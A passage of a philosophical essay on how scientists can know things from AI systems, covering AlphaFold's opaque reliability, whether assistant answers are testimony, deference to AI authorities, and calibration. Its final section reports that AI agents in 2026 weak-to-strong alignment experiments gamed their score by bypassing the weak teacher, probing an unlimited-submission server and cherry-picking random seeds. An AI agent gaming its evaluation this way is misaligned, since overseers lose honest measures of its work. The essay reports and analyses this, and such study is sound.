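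People and AI systems are also less alike here than Peters suggests. A crystallographer can point to the map to explain why she placed a loop where she did, and others can recompute the map from her data, as Terwilliger's team did. The confidence score that comes with an AlphaFold prediction is a reason to expect the loop to be right, but it gives other scientists no evidence about the loop to re-examine.

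Still, a nurse can examine nothing but her thermometer's reading, and she would know the temperature even if the manufacturer had gone out of business and nobody could be held responsible. Koskinen has identified a real difference between AlphaFold and a colleague, which affects how scientists find out about mistakes and who has to correct them. But the difference doesn't show that the biologist lacks knowledge. Whether she knows depends on how likely the prediction was to be wrong and on what she knows about that likelihood.

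### How to establish reliability from outside

Biologists therefore need a way to judge the reliability of a process they cannot inspect. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed computational reliabilism for this purpose. They apply Goldman's reliabilism to computer simulations but, unlike Goldman, also expect researchers to give reasons for thinking that their tests of the simulation are reliable. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

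They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness, a history of use, and expert knowledge. They had simulations in mind, and Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are new to philosophy. This raises the question of how well each source works for AlphaFold.

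Verification means checking that a program correctly solves its intended mathematical model, and validation means comparing its results with the world. Engineers who simulate airflow over a wing can do both because they start from known equations. AlphaFold's developers did not write down equations for folding, so they can verify that the computer runs the network correctly but not that the network has learned the right thing. Confidence in its predictions therefore has to rest almost entirely on validation.

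Zakharova (2025), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, concludes that these standard procedures cannot establish AlphaFold's reliability when it predicts unknown structures. This seems too pessimistic. Nobody making predictions in a CASP trial knows the structures, so the trial does test how well AlphaFold predicts unknown ones. It remains uncertain whether proteins whose structures nobody has measured are like the ones in the trials.

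**Robustness.** Researchers can also compare models that rest on different assumptions. If the models produce the same result, it is less likely to be caused by a quirk of one model's design. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of whole populations linked by travel. The two gave similar times for the epidemic's peak, but the second had 5 to 10% more of the population falling ill.

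A biologist can check an AlphaFold prediction by running the same sequence through RoseTTAFold, a rival system. Agreement between the two is some evidence that the prediction is right, but both were trained on the Protein Data Bank and may make the same errors where its data are missing. AlphaFold can also predict a different shape for the same protein if the user removes some of the related sequences from its input. Some proteins do switch between shapes, so the new prediction isn't necessarily wrong, but the biologist needs other evidence to tell whether her protein does.

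AlphaFold has a long record of use for such a young system. Crystallographers often need a good guess at a structure before they can interpret their data, and AlphaFold supplied a good enough guess for 208 of 215 difficult proteins. Other teams have fitted its predictions into blurred images of the nuclear pore, a large assembly of proteins that controls what enters and leaves the cell's nucleus.

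Song (2026) argues that AlphaFold's predictions are reliable because of such connections with other scientific work and the communities that do it, rather than because of mere correspondence with external objects. The connections do help to expose mistakes, since a badly wrong prediction would not have fitted the crystallographers' data. But a prediction is right only if the protein has the predicted shape, however much other work uses it. And a history of successes in cases where errors would have been noticed is weaker evidence about cases where they would not.

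Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source by itself. Structural biologists know which arrangements of atoms are physically possible, so they can reject an absurd prediction, but a plausible error is harder for them to catch. They seem cautious about AlphaFold. A critical blog, the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, cites a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6% of structural biologists said they usually or always trust its results, though people can find a prediction useful without trusting it.

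### The predictions nobody tests

In many projects AlphaFold's reliability hardly matters, because someone later tests what it suggests. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is correct. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that opacity does no harm in the context of discovery.

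One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric and algebraic properties were connected, but didn't know how. They trained a neural network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from the geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which strongly suggested that the connection existed. They then worked out which three geometric quantities contributed most to the network's accuracy and used them to formulate a conjecture. After constructing counterexamples, they refined the conjecture and proved it. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so it would still be valid if the network's success had been a fluke.

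Biologists have used AlphaFold in the same way. One team was studying midnolin, a protein that helps cells break down other proteins. AlphaFold predicted that two parts of midnolin close around a strand of the target protein. When the team altered or deleted that strand in several targets, midnolin no longer bound to them. This experiment is their evidence for the mechanism, and it doesn't matter how AlphaFold arrived at the suggestion. Koskinen agrees with Duede about such cases.

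However, Duede puts protein folding itself in the context of justification, because the network's outputs are the findings there. He thinks that opacity then prevents scientists from evaluating the reasons for a finding, and that a good record on test data usually falls short of what most disciplines require. If he is right, nearly all of the 214 million structures in the database lack proper justification. Zakharova points out that scientists use them anyway. For instance, drug developers have used a program to design molecules that fit a predicted structure, then tested the molecules in the laboratory without measuring the structure. If a molecule works, that is some evidence that the prediction was right about the place where it binds, but little evidence about the rest of the protein.

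Terwilliger's team suggests calling every untested prediction a hypothesis, which is sensible advice for a laboratory but groups together claims with very different support. For a biologist who wants to know whether two proteins are distantly related, an error of 1 Å in a predicted structure hardly matters, because the structures of such proteins often differ by 2 or 3 Å. If the confidence scores are high and the protein is similar to ones that experimenters have measured, she can plausibly know that the protein has roughly the predicted fold.

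A chemist who wants to know which way a certain side chain points is in a worse position. Terwilliger's team estimates that between 7 and 20% of the side chains AlphaFold predicts with moderate or high confidence are wrong. Even if this one is right, the chemist could too easily have believed something false by the same method, so the belief is not safe. The chemist therefore hasn't learned which way the side chain points, though the file may be the same one that told the biologist what they wanted to know.

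### Zakharova's trilemma

Zakharova thinks that AlphaFold's untested predictions can be scientific knowledge, but that accepting this has a surprising consequence. She sets out three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it can be derived from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
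3. Scientific knowledge cannot be "strongly opaque", meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

If untested predictions count as knowledge only when a known theory backs them, and AlphaFold's predictions are knowledge, then scientific knowledge must already include some principle of protein folding. But biologists have no such principle. If one exists, it is somewhere in the network, where nobody can read it, which makes it strongly opaque.

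Zakharova argues that AlphaFold produces knowledge. Scientists use its predictions just as they use measured structures, so she thinks calling the predictions "quasi-knowledge" would change only the label. Scientists have also accepted untested predictions before. She says physicists knew for decades that black holes exist before anyone had direct evidence of one.

In that case, though, they had derived the prediction from general relativity, which was already well tested. Similarly, astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they can derive its return from well-tested theory. Zakharova argues that a record of accurate predictions cannot replace a theory. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets may know the odds, but she does not know that her ticket will lose. Zakharova also thinks it would be implausible to count a "science guru's" next forecast as scientific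 knowledge, even if he had often foreseen Nobel-worthy discoveries.

Zakharova therefore gives up the claim that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. She relies on Alexander Bird's view that the scientific community as a whole can know something that none of its members knows. For Bird, scientific knowledge must be statable as a proposition, have passed through procedures that tend to remove falsehoods, such as peer review, and feed into further research or decisions. A textbook in a library can therefore contain knowledge even if nobody now remembers what is in it. Bird's examples are all things that people could look up, but Zakharova regards this as incidental. She holds, more radically, that a principle no human will ever grasp can be scientific knowledge if the system containing it is properly integrated into science.

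But it is doubtful that AlphaFold contains a principle of this kind. Zakharova assumes for the sake of argument that it does, and leaves open whether the network uses shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold in nature. Some evidence suggests that it has learned more than shortcuts. Kovalevskiy and his colleagues describe a study in which AlphaFold received no related sequences and was still very good at ranking candidate structures by how close they were to the true one. The researchers inferred that it had learned something like the energy of a folded chain, but that it needed related sequences or a known structure to search for the best fold.

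Even if the network contains a principle, the principle does not clearly meet Bird's conditions. Other scientists have tested the predictions and built on them, but they have never examined the principle. Zakharova answers that the distinction is slight, since the principle guides research through the predictions. By the same reasoning, whatever happens in a crystallographer's brain when she recognises a good map would also count as scientific knowledge, which seems too broad a use of the term.

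It would be simpler to drop the requirement that an untested prediction must come from a known theory. Zakharova considers a weaker requirement, which would also allow predictions derived from enough data by methods that reliably filter out errors. She objects that this shows only that AlphaFold is reliable, which she had already assumed, and doesn't explain how we could know predictions that depend on an unknown principle. But people measured temperatures with mercury thermometers for more than a century before physicists worked out what heat is, and they only needed to know that the mercury rose when things got hotter.

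AlphaFold also differs from the lottery. A ticket holder knows only the odds, whereas AlphaFold's prediction depends on the sequence of the particular protein, and its confidence score varies from one residue to the next. The guru is much like Simon, the Martian mathematician. If people had tested his forecasts as thoroughly as biologists have tested AlphaFold, it would not be absurd to say they could learn things from him. Zakharova objects that we would then have to give him the Nobel Prize. But a prize rewards an achievement, and foreseeing a discovery is a different achievement from making it. The Nobel committee honoured Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind in 2024 for developing a model that predicts protein structures, not for discovering 200 million structures one by one.

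## An answer from a conversational assistant

AlphaFold answers one kind of question and gives a tested confidence score for every part of its answer. Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about almost anything in prose, and the reader has to judge from the prose how far to believe the answer. Suppose an ecologist asks an assistant what published studies show about whether planting hedgerows beside wheat fields reduces aphid damage. It lists 140 papers and answers that hedgerows reduce the damage by about a fifth, mainly in small fields. She believes this without opening any of them and starts to plan an experiment.

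She now has a belief about the literature and a belief about hedgerows. The belief about hedgerows could be false even if the assistant summed up the studies perfectly, because the studies could be wrong. Readers of review articles have always run that risk, but the way she formed her belief about the literature is new. Philosophers disagree about what to call it. They would call it testimony if a colleague had told her the same thing, and reading an instrument if she had taken a number from a gauge.

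### A speaker or an instrument

*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) compares asking a friend who the 39th president of the United States was with typing the same question into ChatGPT. Both answer Jimmy Carter, and the person who asked believes it. Christopher Green, whom Iizuka discusses, thinks the machine's output is testimony if the hearer understands the same content, uses the same abilities and has the same experience of being told something as they would with a friend's answer. By that test, the ecologist has received testimony.

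Most philosophers refuse to count machines as testifiers because of what they think a speaker must be. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this refusal. A testifier must intend to tell someone something, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be something people can trust in the strong sense, as they trust a colleague who could betray them. The historian Steven Shapin found a similar moral element in seventeenth-century England, where scientists took a gentleman's word because they supposed that he, unlike a merchant or a labourer, was under no economic pressure to lie.

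Sanford Goldberg defends the assumption about responsibility by observing that when a computer gives us false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the computer, but not the computer itself. Elizabeth Fricker calls the automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making statements but aren't. She doesn't deny that people can learn from them, though. She accepts that a passenger who finds out that the voice is automated has as much reason as before to believe the announcements about the trains.

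Billy Wheeler proposed a different qualification in 2020, that a testifier is something that can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. He argued that some machines can do this. Iizuka later doubted that the ChatGPT of the time could, but that doubt has become harder to maintain as assistants have grown more capable. Wheeler's qualification matters to the ecologist because she needs to ask whether a gauge is accurate, but with a source that can withhold information, she also needs to ask what it left out.

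Ernest Sosa has the best-developed account of knowledge from instruments. He requires that the instrument be reliable in the situation and that the user have some non-arbitrary ground for assuming so, such as a run of good readings or another person's recommendation. Freiman thinks this theory fits assistants badly, because a nurse has to turn a thermometer's reading into a claim about temperature, whereas an assistant's output is already a claim. He therefore proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that expresses a proposition, seems to the recipient like something a person would say, and was generated and delivered without any other human being directly involved.

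The answer the ecologist received fits that description, but this doesn't settle whether she should believe it. Bell (2026) makes this complaint about new categories generally in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. He would reserve the word "testimony" for human beings and reason about an assistant *as if* it were a human testifier, while watching for where the comparison fails.

### Learning from words

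One argument that only persons can testify is that a speaker passes her own knowledge on to the hearer, and something without beliefs has no knowledge to pass on. Jennifer Lackey's best-known argument against this view describes a creationist schoolteacher whose job requires her to teach evolution. She teaches it accurately but doesn't believe it, and her pupils come to know things about evolution that she doesn't know. Lackey concludes that people learn from a speaker's words rather than her beliefs, so the speaker's statements have to be reliable.

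This removes one objection to learning from an assistant, but Lackey does not call its output testimony. Part of her definition seems to allow this, since an act of communication can count as testimony if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey the information. But as Freiman points out, she also restricts testimony to persons, on the ground that persons have intentions, desires and motives. This restriction fits poorly with her own example, in which the teacher's convictions make no difference to what the pupils learn.

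Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, uses the same teacher to discuss trust. He agrees that her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. But a pupil who had abandoned a religious upbringing because of her lessons would feel betrayed to discover that she had only been giving the official line. Pritchard concludes that a trustworthy informant has to present what she believes to be true. He thinks an assistant could never do this, because it understands nothing of what it produces. Even if he is right, the pupils still know what she taught them about evolution.

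Lackey's example is less reassuring once we consider why the teacher's lessons are reliable. They follow a syllabus backed by biologists who believe what is in it and have the evidence. The ecologist's answer similarly relies on the people who counted the aphids, but none of them concluded that 140 papers together show a reduction of a fifth, mainly in small fields. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) treats this as a difference between AI output and human testimony, because the system generates or frames the claim itself rather than only transmitting a belief that someone holds elsewhere. By Lackey's standard this need not matter, as long as such summaries are usually right. But checking whether they are is harder, because the summary has no author who has read the papers and could vouch for it.

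### Taking the answer at face value

Iizuka proposes that we classify the belief by what the user does with the output. A user who takes it at face value regards the assistant as a testifier, while one who treats it as a sign and infers something else from it regards the assistant as an instrument.

People sometimes treat each other as instruments in this sense. Iizuka imagines a man who sees all colours reversed and reports that the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him can learn from his report that the sky is blue. Joseph Kennedy, the investor, supposedly sold his shares before the crash of 1929 because a shoeshine boy had advised him to buy. Iizuka used ChatGPT in a similar way to translate philosophy into Japanese. It often mistranslated technical terms such as "reliabilism" and "defeat", but the errors followed patterns, so anyone who knew the patterns could correct the errors.

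An instrument in this sense must be stable, so that its output depends on the facts in a constant way, and its user must know what that way is. The output need not be true. A clock that always runs ten minutes fast is a good source for someone who knows that it does. Iizuka notes that users can learn an assistant's habits more easily than a colleague's. They can ask an assistant the same question twenty times in different words, which would be rude to do to a colleague, and millions of other users compare notes about the assistant.

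But assistants are not always stable. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) cites a 2023 finding that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions varied with the order of the options. A developer can also replace the model, and users may not notice if the new one lacks habits they had spent months learning to expect.

The ecologist took her answer at face value, so on Iizuka's scheme she regarded the assistant as a testifier. That doesn't oblige her to believe everything it produces. Iizuka offers a simple model of a user who filters. Let *a* be the probability that the assistant's claim is true, and let *b* be the probability that the user judges a claim correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. She then accepts a true claim with probability *ab* and a false one with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The probability that a claim she has accepted is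 true is therefore

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

A researcher who judges answers well can get mostly true beliefs from a rather poor source. If the assistant is right 60% of the time and she judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%, of the answers she accepts are true.

The ecologist can't judge this answer well because she hasn't read the papers. If she does no better than a coin toss, *b* is one half and the formula reduces to *a*, so her filtering achieves nothing. The model also assumes that she judges true and false claims equally well, which is doubtful when both come in the same confident prose. Suppose the assistant is right 70% of the time, and she accepts 95% of its true claims but also 80% of its false ones. Out of every hundred claims, she then accepts 66.5 true ones and 24 false ones, so about 73% of the claims she accepts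 are true. Iizuka leaves how well people filter to be determined by experiment, partly because assistants may not show signs of error as people do.

Whether the answer counts as testimony or as an instrument's reading makes surprisingly little difference to whether she is justified, since Wheeler and Sosa both require the machine to be reliable. It matters more for whether she may believe the answer by default, which anti-reductionists allow only for testimony, and for who is responsible for a mistake. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is too strict for the same reason as in the AlphaFold case, since a nurse can know a temperature even if nobody takes responsibility for her thermometer. But it is a real loss that, if the summary of the 140 papers is wrong,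 nobody ever asserted it.

The ecologist can also treat the assistant as an instrument for some purposes and as an expert for others. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue that "scientific instrument" and "expert" may not be mutually exclusive categories for AI. She can ask for the assistant's test results, as she would for a new gauge, and ask it follow-up questions, as she would with an expert.

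### Whether an assistant can be an authority

Even if the assistant is a source the researcher may learn from, it could be comparable to a well-read friend, or it could be a source she ought to defer to. Philosophers call the second kind an epistemic authority, meaning someone who is in a substantially better position than you on some subject and is able and prepared to help you find out about it. The usual example is a patient's doctor.

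Rico Hauswald has considered whether AI systems can be authorities too. The standard objection is that an authority knows or understands more than a novice, and a system without beliefs knows and understands nothing. Hauswald saw three possible responses, which were to deny that the systems are authorities, credit them with beliefs, or change the definition of an authority, and he chose the last. On his account, a user defers to an AI system when she takes its outputs to indicate that certain things are true, strongly enough for her to believe them. She is right to do so only if the outputs are reliably connected with the truth.

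Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, gives two arguments against this. "Bullshit", in the sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word, is talk produced without concern for whether it is true. If language models are bullshit machines, Mizrahi argues, they do not deserve the respect people owe to an authority. They do not deserve it either if they cannot take responsibility for their outputs and nobody can hold them accountable. Hauswald answered in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with an article called *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*

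The title is a fair challenge to the first argument. A person who doesn't care whether he is right will usually be wrong more often, but the connection is much weaker in a machine. A thermometer can be accurate without caring about truth, and developers can train a system on whether its answers are correct without giving it any regard for correctness. Testing the system's answers is the way to find out whether they are reliable.

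Mizrahi's argument from responsibility is harder to dismiss, but it seems to be more about respect than belief. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) similarly denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, and that people are obliged to rely on a system because its predictions are accurate. One can accept both claims and still think the ecologist would be foolish to prefer her own guess to a much better source. Like Hardwig, Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks laypeople can reasonably defer to experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. She adds that people could use opaque AI responsibly if they had ways to tell that it is trustworthy, as they do with experts.

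These ways are hard to find. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and finds that chatbots present a new challenge. For instance, readers can often spot a careless website by its appearance and can usually recognize a crank by their writing style. But the ecologist's summary would have looked just as professional if half the papers had been about the wrong insect.

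### Replacing one's own reasons

Suppose she has good grounds to regard the assistant as an authority on agricultural ecology, but years of fieldwork have led her to think that hedgerows do very little. Linda Zagzebski, building on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, holds that an authority's judgement should *preempt* the hearer's own reasons, meaning it should replace them instead of being weighed alongside them. Her main argument is that if someone is reliably better than you at answering a kind of question, you will do best by adopting their answers. If you mix in your own opinion, you will sometimes depart from the better source, and you will usually be wrong when you do.

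Suppose that, on routine yes-or-no questions in her field, the ecologist is right 85% of the time and the assistant 98%, and that their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 such questions, they will disagree on 164 on average. The assistant will be right in 147 of those cases and the ecologist in 17. Unless she can tell which 17, she should defer to the assistant whenever they disagree.

The same figures also show what preemption leaves out. She and the assistant agree on the other 836 questions, and they are right about 833 of them, or 99.6%. When they disagree, the assistant is right about 90% of the time. If she has set her own opinion aside completely, she will be 98% confident in both situations, which is too low in one and too high in the other. Her opinion should never change her answer here, but it should change how sure she is, and so how soon she goes and looks at a paper. (If she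 formed her opinion from the same review articles that went into the assistant's training, their mistakes are not independent, and agreement is worth less than this.)

Lange rejects preemption for AI systems and defends a total evidence view, on which the assistant's output is one of the user's reasons, though often a weighty one. He thinks the familiar objections to preemption are more serious with AI. An authority may not have considered everything the hearer knows, and users impressed by a system's record may assume that it has. A person who defers to the wrong authority can become trapped, because the authority also shapes what she hears next, and an AI system can do this without her noticing. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with a system's bare verdict loses her reasons without receiving any new ones.

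In place of preemption Lange proposes that users defer to an established AI authority by default, but withhold or revisit their deference in any of four circumstances. For the ecologist they would look like this:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system. Perhaps the developer tested the assistant on medical literature and nobody has tested it on farming.
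- **Undermined reliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. She might learn that the assistant tends to count several reports of one field trial as separate studies.
- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees, such as a recent review by specialists.
- **Novel evidence.** She has reasons of her own that the assistant plausibly did not consider. A colleague may have told her about two large trials that found no effect and never reached a journal.

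These conditions are sensible, but they fit Lange's general view less well than he suggests. If the output is a reason to weigh, the researcher's belief should gradually weaken or strengthen as other reasons come in. His rule has her either defer or withhold judgment, which is closer to preemption with a list of exceptions.

The ecologist's case also shows how much the total evidence view requires of the user. She has read none of the papers, so apart from her fieldwork she has little to weigh. For someone with no evidence of her own, the total evidence view and preemption recommend the same belief, and Lange finds preemption most compelling for laypeople in that position. His conditions would still protect her, but only if she knows enough to notice when they apply. Someone who hasn't read a paper on aphids for five years will not hear about the unpublished trials. Lange counts this need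 for knowledge in favour of his account, because it gives experts a reason to keep up their skills. But it may also mean that the account will become harder to follow the longer people rely on assistants.

He admits that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, ongoing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the four conditions arises. His closest examples are narrow systems, such as rigorously clinically validated programs for reading medical images. A general assistant works across many domains, so users have no single record of its accuracy to consult.

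### What an overall score hides

The strength of the track-record argument depends on the quality of the record. Suppose testers ask an assistant 1,000 questions about what the literature shows. Nine hundred are routine questions, on which there are many studies that mostly agree, and the other hundred are frontier questions, on which the studies are few or conflicting.

| Kind of question | Asked | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
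|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| Frontier | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 952 | 48 | 95.2% |

A researcher who knows only the overall error rate will expect about one wrong answer in 21. On frontier questions, however, three in ten answers are wrong, more than six times that rate. Researchers are likely to ask frontier questions because they work on what the literature has not settled.

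Suppose the ecologist is right about 85% of the routine questions and, because this is her specialty, 80% of the frontier ones. Her overall score is 84.5%, far below the assistant's. If she applies the track-record argument to the totals, she will defer on everything and lower her chance of being right on the frontier questions from 80% to 70%. If she defers only on the routine questions, they will get 962 right together, more than either could alone. The argument for preemption is sound within each kind of question, but she can't use it to work out which kind she is asking.

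Her hedgerow question may even be of both kinds. The assistant said in one sentence that hedgerows reduce aphid damage, "mainly in small fields." Perhaps 130 of the papers support the first claim and only four support the qualification.

This is the generality problem again, and the obvious remedy is for her to check a sample of answers herself. Suppose she checks 60 and finds no errors. That is somewhat reassuring, but it lets her exclude, with the usual 95% confidence, only error rates above roughly 5%. An assistant that was wrong 5% of the time would have a 0.95^60, or 4.6%, chance of getting 60 answers in a row right, and one that was wrong 3% of the time would do so about one time in six.

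It also matters which answers she checks. A random 60 would include about six frontier answers, and even at an error rate of 30%, all six would be correct about 12% of the time. Routine answers are quicker to verify, but 60 of them would contain no errors 30% of the time, and she would learn nothing about the frontier from checking them. Ten frontier answers would include at least one error 97% of the time, so if she has one afternoon, she should check those.

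Pritchard would say that even an excellent track record is not enough for knowledge. He accepts that generative AI may be reliable, meaning very probably right, but denies that it is safe. He compares it to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, very nearly fails whenever someone pulls the cord, so no sensible skydiver would trust it. He concludes that nobody gains knowledge by trusting such a system's output.

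The parachute shows that reliability and safety are different, but whether an assistant resembles it depends on how its errors are distributed. If the 18 wrong answers to the routine questions are scattered at random, so that a slight change of wording could have turned any right answer into a wrong one, then every right answer was a near miss and Pritchard's verdict is fair. But if all 18 concern papers that journals had retracted, and the ecologist's question involves no such papers, the assistant could not easily have misled her. She can get some evidence about this by asking her question in several forms, including one that presupposes the opposite answer. Pritchard is surely right about the frontier questions, where three answers in ten are wrong, but his conclusion covers generative AI as a whole, which seems too large a class to have one answer.

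### Confidence, fluency and stated reasons

The ecologist would not need to sort her questions if the assistant did it for her. A source is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. If an assistant gave 98% confidence on routine questions and 70% on frontier ones, she could see at once which answers to check.

But calibration has the same weakness as accuracy when testers report only an overall figure. An assistant that attached 95% confidence to all 1,000 answers would look almost perfectly calibrated, because 95.2% of them are right. It would be somewhat underconfident on the routine questions and badly overconfident on the frontier ones, and she couldn't use its confidence to tell the two kinds apart.

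Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, make a related distinction between accuracy and what they call epistemic humility, a system's capacity to show users the limits of its competence when they are deciding whether to rely on it. An accurate system can lack this humility if it overstates its certainty about answers that happen to be correct. Humility also requires the system to keep its warnings when the user pushes back or asks for confirmation. The ecologist's assistant would fail to do this if she replied, "So hedgerows work, then?" and it dropped the qualification about small fields.

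Research suggests that generative AI systems often express unwarranted confidence, attribute evidence to the wrong sources and leave out uncertainty that matters. A system may also do impressively on one task and fail unexpectedly on a similar one, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes 2025) reports that newer models were getting better at many tasks but were also increasingly willing to answer questions they got wrong. Assistants have improved a great deal since then, so an error rate measured in 2025 is a poor guide to an assistant released this month. But improvement alone would not solve the problem Landes describes. If an assistant used to decline 40 out of 100 frontier questions and now answers all of them, it may give more right answers and more wrong ones, and the user no longer gets a warning on those 40.

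People do not reliably compensate for this by spotting the errors themselves. Karnatak and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 indicating that users may treat a fluent, confident answer as credible even when its presentation does not reflect whether it is accurate or well supported. Guingrich and colleagues report documented cases in which people were more likely to seek out and act on a language model's suggestions than another person's, even an expert's. In terms of Iizuka's model, fluency makes users accept both true and false claims more often. Checking whether people agree with the system when it is right does not help much either. Karnatak and colleagues note that someone may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence, or merely because the interface encouraged her to, and the two cases look the same from outside.

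The assistant also explained that hedgerows shelter the insects that eat aphids, and it named six field trials as the most important evidence. The ecologist might want to know whether these reasons support the conclusion, which she can find out by opening the six papers. Karnatak and colleagues stress that citations alone are not enough for this. She has to be able to see whether a source supports the particular claim and why the system selected it, and to challenge the answer if the source does not support it.

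The other question is whether those reasons produced the answer. The assistant might have repeated the conclusion of a popular article in its training data and then found six trials to support it. Lange holds that current AI systems do not provide reasons in the way people do, and Ross gives reasons to doubt that a short explanation could be complete. She quotes the observation that no user can be expected to understand why a system made a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contributed to it. She also describes how a system can reach much the same decisions after developers have removed all information about race, by combining postcode and university. A list of the inputs would not show that this combination was standing in for race.

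To get some evidence of whether the answer came from the six trials, the ecologist could ask again with the trials withheld, or with altered versions in which the hedgerows had no effect. If the assistant gave the same answer and explained it just as confidently, the trials probably hadn't produced it. But she could infer little from one such test about her next question, because the same assistant might use its sources faithfully on one topic and not on another.

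If she reads the papers, she can judge the argument on its merits, as she would a colleague's, and it doesn't matter how the assistant arrived at it. If she doesn't read them, the stated reasons are only evidence that the assistant has done the work, and they are weak evidence if it would have written equally good reasons for a conclusion it reached some other way.

She has to decide how much of this checking is worth doing. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that assessing the reliability of a belief formed with a computer requires considering the person using it and what is at stake, as well as the computer itself. If the ecologist only wants to choose between two sites for a pilot study, a 5% chance of error is tolerable, and even a 30% chance might be, since the experiment will show her if she was wrong. If her belief is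 going to lead a ministry to pay farmers to plant hedgerows, someone should read the four papers about small fields.

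## Alignment experiments run by AI agents

The ecologist had no score for her assistant's summary, but in two studies in 2026, researchers working with Anthropic gave AI agents problems on which a separate program could score every attempt. The problems came from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The agents, which are AI assistants that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, wrote code, ran experiments and decided what to try next. Anyone can read the scores without following the agents' work, but it is harder to say what a reader then knows.

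### A strong student with a weak teacher

If AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, those people will sometimes give them wrong feedback. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) studies a small version of this problem, with a weak language model in the role of the human supervisor. The weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Ideally, the stronger model ends up much better than the weak one.

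In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The team measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which is

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and a student that reaches 65% scores 0.25 because it has recovered a quarter of the gap.

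Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of these scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. The agents' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. The comparison is uneven, since two people working eight-hour days would have put in only 112 hours, and these two were tuning other people's methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the study in April, also says that the team deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

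### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score that didn't involve learning from a weak teacher. One side task was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. An agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a similar coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

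Agents also exploited the scoring server, which accepted unlimited submissions. An agent could change its answer to a single question and resubmit, and if the score went up, the new answer was correct. Some agents trained the same model many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training, and kept whichever version scored best. Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited submissions had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.

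Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. But none of the authors had predicted the tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. A second set of test questions, which came from a different source in maths and were harder in coding, did not expose the shortcuts, presumably because the same patterns held there. Results on other tasks are therefore more informative about whether the methods worked.

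The team applied two of the best methods from the chat task to maths and coding, changing only their settings. The better one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses from before training, and those were much less accurate for code.

The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, although Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective. The method estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the strong model's own predictions. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of obtaining those predictions was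 too crude. The trial shows that a good score on small models may not carry over to a large one, but it didn't test the method that scored 0.97.

### Ten failures, one at a time

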